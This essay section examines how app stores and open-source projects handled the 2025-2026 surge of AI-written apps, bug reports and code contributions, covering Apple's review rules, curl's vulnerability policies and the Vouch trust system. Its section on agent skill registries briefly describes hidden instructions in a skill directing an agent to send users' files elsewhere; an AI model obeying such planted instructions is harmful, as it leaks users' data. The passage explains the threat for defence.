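California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. A 2025 amendment moved its start to 2 August 2026. The act requires companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in the output, offer users a visible one, and provide a free tool that recognises their own output. From 1 January 2027, the amendment also requires large social networks, search engines and file-sharing services to show users the origin data that a file carries, and forbids them from knowingly removing it. Fewer content credentials should then disappear on upload, but these rules do not cover ordinary book or game stores.

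China has the broadest rules of the three. Since September 2025 it has required visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that it penalises people who remove labels and people who label human work as AI-made. When reviewing an app, a store must ask the developer whether it generates content with AI and, if so, check how that content is labelled. The rules leave the store to judge the app's quality.

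## AI-written apps and code contributions, 2025 to 2026

China's labelling rules leave stores to judge the quality of AI-made apps, and in 2026 Apple had far more apps to judge. The number of new apps in its store each year fell by almost half between 2016 and 2024, then rose 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026, the store added 235,800 apps, 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025. These figures come from the research firm Sensor Tower, as reported in The Information's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* The data company Appfigures counted a first-quarter rise of 80%, according to Digital Today.

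The App Store gained almost 560,000 new apps in the first six months of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025, according to TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps*. The likely cause is vibe coding, in which a person describes an app in plain language and an AI tool writes the code. Two of the best-known tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, came out in 2025.

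TechSpot reports that downloads grew only 3% in 2025 and 2% in 2026 up to July. If new apps as a group kept the same share of downloads, the average new app got about 45% fewer than in 2025. This does not prove that the new apps are bad. People who already have the apps they need will not download many more, however good the new ones are, and someone who builds a rota app for her choir needs only 30 downloads. Still, as on Steam, most of the new apps probably never reach customers, and the extra work falls first on the store's reviewers.

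### Two days or several weeks

9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* reports that Apple said in April that it processed 90% of submissions within 48 hours, with an average of 1.5 days, and that a human reviewed every one. But developers who submitted apps in March reported waits of 7 to 30 days or more, mostly before a reviewer picked up the app, according to The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple's App Store, and Apple is fighting back*. In Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026), several game studios also complained of long waits in October. One had five apps that had waited more than a week at Apple, while Google Play had approved all five within a day.

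Reports of weeks-long waits and Apple's 90% figure can both be true, because most submissions are updates to existing apps. Apple was handling over 200,000 submissions a week in early 2026, so the other 10% came to over 20,000. About 18,000 new apps were reaching the store each week, and all of them could have waited for weeks without contradicting Apple's figure.

By October Apple was handling 378,000 submissions a week. It told Mobilegamer.biz that it now reviewed updates first, and that reviews averaged 14 hours for minor updates and 1.5 days across all submissions. If nine in ten submissions were minor updates, the rest must have taken nearly ten days on average. The delays fell mainly on new apps, and one studio with a five-year-old game had noticed no change.

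Google Play's review times stayed about the same, but its two-week closed test still delays some newcomers. Caddora's *Seventeen store rejections in three months* (2026) logs the rejections of one developer who builds apps with AI tools. In October the closed test held back one of the apps. Apple rejected the developer's apps 13 times between August and November, seven of them over the name, wording or pictures in the store listing. A developer can fix such faults in minutes, so finding them does little to separate good apps from bad ones.

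More than a dozen apps that impersonated Meta's Ads Manager, a tool for running Facebook ads, got past Apple's reviewers. Apple removed them after an extensive investigation, according to AppleInsider's *Apple pulls fake Meta Ads Manager apps, but ignores the larger pattern* (2026). With the 500 reviewers it had at the time of the Epic trial, Apple would have about three minutes per submission, though it has expanded its use of automation.

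### The June 2026 rule

On 8 June 2026 Apple rewrote guideline 4.3(b), its rule against spam. Developers may not submit apps that are "indistinguishable from what's already widely available", according to the text in 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines*. In crowded categories such as dating, flashlight, wallpaper and fortune-telling, Apple now accepts new apps only if they are meaningfully different or better. It may also remove existing apps in these categories if their developers do not update or improve them, or if they "do not attract customers". Developers who keep submitting kinds of apps that Apple considers worthless, such as fart and burp apps, may lose their accounts.

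Apple could already reject copycat apps, but it can now also remove ones it has approved, according to PYMNTS's *Apple Updates App Store Rules to Remove Copycat Apps*. The new rule targets working clones and template apps, which Bichler and Gopal classify separately because a validity check cannot catch them. To apply the rule, a reviewer has to judge whether an app adds anything, which Apple's review had mostly left to customers.

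Apple can easily remove apps that nobody uses because it already counts downloads, which gives it evidence that was not available when the app was first reviewed. But Apple has not said how few customers is too few, or over what period. Makers of junk apps can buy downloads to avoid removal, while an honest developer may lose a simple timer app that has 40 loyal users. Download counts are also a poor test of quality that customers cannot see. For example, the most useful improvement to a flashlight app may be that it does not pass on the user's location, but this will not attract customers if they cannot see it.

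The rule also favours established apps, because a new dating app must be different from the others, while an old one only has to keep its customers and stay up to date. And it gives reviewers more room to reject apps wrongly. One small studio told Mobilegamer.biz that Apple had flagged its games as spam or copies because of generic gameplay or visual style, both of which most puzzle games share with dozens of others.

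### Apps that write apps

Apple also restricted apps that let people build other apps on an iPhone. Its guideline 2.5.2 bars apps from downloading or running code that changes what the app does. According to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026), The Information reported in March 2026 that Apple was blocking updates to two such apps, Replit and Vibecode, until they changed how they worked. A third app, Anything, had been in the store since November 2025, and its co-founder, Dhruv Amin, said people had used it to publish thousands of apps there. Apple stopped accepting its updates in December and removed it on 26 March, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026).

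Apple said it objected to apps that broke its guidelines, not to vibe coding itself, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple steps up crackdown on vibe coding apps*. The rule does have a sound purpose, because an app that generates and runs new code can do things no reviewer has seen, much like the apps that swapped in hidden image tools after approval. The new code also runs with whatever permissions the user has given the app, such as access to the camera.

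If that were Apple's only reason, it should have accepted running the generated code in a web browser, which already runs unreviewed code from any website and keeps it away from other apps' data. Apple reportedly accepted this from Replit, according to The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe-coding apps from publishing updates*. But when Amin submitted an update that moved Anything's previews to a browser, Apple refused it and removed the app, though the update may have had other faults.

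Other reported demands are harder to explain as security measures. The Decoder reports that Apple demanded that Vibecode remove its option to make apps for Apple devices. An app made that way has to pass review before other people can get it from the App Store, so removing the option would not make them safer. Gadget Hacks, a minor site, reports that Apple restored the app Anything and then removed it again, telling the company that it could not market itself as an app maker, a restriction that does not affect what the app's code can do.

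Apple's own program for making iPhone apps, Xcode, runs only on Macs, and Apple had recently updated it to work with AI coding agents. Xcode is free, but someone who can build an app on her phone has less need of a Mac. A small tool that runs inside Anything also doesn't have to be in the App Store and earns Apple no commission. But the thousands of apps that Anything's users published brought Apple developer fees, and perhaps commissions. Apple may also have wanted fewer apps to review, though it has not said so.

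The evidence therefore supports the ban on running generated code inside an app as a security measure, while the demands about what apps Vibecode could make and how Anything could advertise look more like attempts to protect Apple's control over app-making. But the reports of those demands are secondhand, and Apple did let Replit update its app again. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had denied that it broke the rule and said he was willing to go to court, according to iClarified's *Replit Resolves App Store Dispute With Apple, Releases Agent 4 for iPhone* (2026). On 15 May he announced that the companies had resolved the dispute. Replit had gone four months without an update, which a smaller company might not have survived.

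### Paying for review or skipping the queue

Phillip Shoemaker, Apple's former head of review, says the company more than once discussed charging for reviews while he worked there. He predicts, in a passage Tsai quotes, that it will now do so. Under the system he describes, developers would get four free updates a year, those with "VIP" status might get 12, and anyone could pay for a faster review.

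Charging for updates would burden careful developers more than mass producers. Suppose each extra review costs $10. A careful developer who updates one app 20 times a year pays for 16 of those updates, or $160. Someone who generates 100 apps and never updates them pays nothing if the first submission of each app is free. If Apple instead charged $10 for every new app and nothing for updates, the careful developer would pay $10 and the mass producer $1,000. Valve's fee on Steam works this way. This fee would still hurt beginners in poor countries, but Apple could refund it, as Valve does, once an app attracted some customers.

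Lex Friedman's proposed programme for trusted developers would burden honest companies less. He points out that Apple promised in 2020 not to hold up bug fixes over breaches of its guidelines, and says developers' complaints suggest it has not kept the promise. But faster review for trusted developers would mean longer waits for others, because the programme would not add any review time.

The queue described earlier, with a capacity of 100 builds a day and 99 arrivals, had an average wait of one day. If four fifths of the builds come from trusted developers, and reviewers interrupt other reviews to take those first, trusted builds take a little over an hour and the others take nearly five days. The average is still one day. Apple's decision to put updates first has the same effect. One reader of Tsai's blog called the trusted programme a way to pull the ladder up. That criticism is fair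 unless newcomers have a clear way to earn trusted status. Another reader doubted that Apple could run the programme well, since scams are easy to find among its top-earning apps.

### Bug reports at cURL

In open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change, the gatekeepers are maintainers rather than a store owner. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which changes and bug reports to act on. One of the best-documented cases is cURL, a free program led by Daniel Stenberg that much other software uses to move data across the internet.

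cURL used to pay a bounty to anyone who reported a genuine security flaw. In 2025 AI tools made it easy to write convincing reports of flaws that did not exist, and Stenberg's small team had to investigate each one. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and after three or four honest answers people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day. On 1 February 2026 cURL ended the bounty.

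The false reports then almost disappeared. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15 to 16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before the surge in AI reports. Ending the bounty probably helped, since made-up reports could no longer earn money. But maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, so better AI models must explain much of the improvement.

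Accurate reports were harder to deal with than false ones. In *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that by May they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg's wife had become worried about his working hours. He could dismiss an invented flaw, but a real one needed a fix, a warning to users and often a new release. Reviewers at Apple or Steam can reject a poor product without having to fix it.

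In July cURL took vulnerability reports only from customers with a paid support contract, according to LWN's *Stenberg: curl summer of bliss*. The team had feared a flood of reports when it reopened on 3 August, but it received only seven in the first week, one of them a confirmed flaw, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 8 August. In *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026), he called the closure possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The closure gave the maintainers a rest but did not reduce the flow of reports for long. In October about ten a day arrived for several days in a row.

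cURL then changed who does the work. Since 26 October, people who find minor flaws have had to report them on the project's public page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that anyone can help to assess and fix them. Only serious flaws stay private. Over 90% of recent submissions were quickly found to be less than serious, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. He accepts that publishing a flaw before there is a fix gives attackers slightly longer to use it.

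He also considered ignoring minor flaws, but cURL cannot keep a real flaw off the CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws that security companies and software makers rely on. The list has an appeals process, so if cURL refuses to list a genuine flaw, someone else will. The maintainers can only refuse reports more firmly when the flaw could never hurt a real user.

*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes what happened after cURL asked Anthropic to scan its code with AI. On 5 November, Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

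The scan therefore found real problems in 41 of 45 cases, a better record than most human testers could claim, but it rated nearly all of them as more serious than they were. Users had not run into these problems, and the reports were very long even when the problem was simple. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs still had no fix, and Stenberg was thinking about leaving the programme if later scans kept producing trivial findings.

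curl's disclosure policy now asks people to explain a problem briefly, in their own voice. This moves a little of the work back to the sender, who has to understand the report well enough to summarise it. An AI can write a short summary too, so the rule mainly helps with people who are careless rather than dishonest.

### Vouching

Strangers also send open-source projects changes to the code, known as pull requests, and AI has made these much easier to produce. cURL now limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. Like Nintendo's limit of five games a year per publisher, this can be evaded by signing up under a second name.

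In February 2026, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, which blocks anyone a project does not already trust. He had noticed that the effort of understanding a program and writing a change used to keep out most poor contributions, and that AI had removed that effort. His guide, *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026), explains the process.

1. The project keeps a text file listing the people it trusts.
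2. When someone who is not on the list submits a change, software can close it automatically, before a maintainer has read it.
3. A trusted member can add the person by writing "vouch" under a message they have posted, and the software updates the file.
4. A member can also "denounce" someone, which blocks them and records a reason.

A newcomer therefore has to get to know a member first, perhaps by posting a sensible question or explaining what she would like to fix. Reading a few lines takes far less time than reviewing a large change she may not understand herself. But AI can also write a sensible question, and talented programmers who dislike introducing themselves will stay away. In the design Hashimoto describes, members lose nothing if they vouch for someone who turns out badly. The system would be stronger if members who vouched carelessly lost the right to vouch.

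Projects can read one another's lists, so a person trusted by one project is welcome in the others. Good contributors then don't have to start again at each project, as newcomers to eBay and Apple do. Sharing lists also spreads mistakes. If ten projects share lists, and each independently has a 5% chance of vouching for a particular bad contributor, the chance that at least one does, and so lets him into all ten, is about 40%. A mistaken denunciation spreads in the same way.

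Vouching suits code contributions because a project loses little by turning down a change it did not ask for. It would be dangerous for security reports, because a stranger may be the only person who has found a serious flaw. If cURL closed that report unread, the flaw would remain for an attacker to find.

### Skills for AI agents

Registries of skills for AI agents combine the problems of app stores with those of open-source projects. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with small programs attached, that tells an agent how to do a task such as filing expenses. If a registry lets anyone publish, a malicious author can hide an attack in a skill. An agent following that skill can use whatever access the user has given it, which may include email and passwords.

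A malware scanner can recognise harmful programs, but the attack may be an ordinary English sentence telling the agent to send a file to a certain address. A registry can have another AI read each skill for such instructions, refuse accounts only a few days old, and hide skills that several users have reported. Reports come only after someone has suffered harm or noticed something odd. The author can also replace a harmless skill with a harmful one after the check, as some app developers do, so the registry has to check every version and agents should install only the exact version it checked.

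The number of malicious skills in a registry matters less if users limit what each skill can access. A skill that can read only a calendar cannot leak passwords. iOS restricts apps in the same way, but in both cases the protection is weaker because users often grant more access than a task needs.

### Who decides, who can appeal and who can leave

| | Apple's App Store | cURL | A project that uses Vouch |
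|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Apple's staff and software | The maintainers | Members whom the project authorises |
| Where someone can appeal | To Apple, then to a court or regulator | In public on GitHub for minor flaws, or through the CVE list | Wherever the project allows, with no procedure built in |
| What leaving costs | Most iPhone customers | The project's name and users | The project's name and users |

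Apple is the only one of the three with a formal appeals process, but developers seem wary of challenging it. The studios that complained to Mobilegamer.biz asked to stay anonymous to protect their relationship with Apple. Replit could threaten to sue because it had investors and press attention, but it still waited four months. Apple earns a commission from many of the apps it approves and competes with some of their developers, so developers whose apps it rejects have reason to doubt its motives.

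cURL's maintainers have less to gain from a wrong refusal, and they now have to defend most of their decisions about minor flaws in public. Anyone who disagrees with them can take the code and start a separate version, which open-source licences allow. The person who does so gets all the code but none of cURL's reputation, and has to persuade other software makers to switch. That is much easier than building a rival to the iPhone, and still too hard for someone who only wants to contribute one change.

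Maintainers can also quit. Apple can use its commissions to hire more reviewers when the queue grows, while cURL closed for a month because a handful of people were exhausted. If they quit permanently, anyone could legally take over the code, but few people know it well enough to tell a serious flaw from a trivial one.
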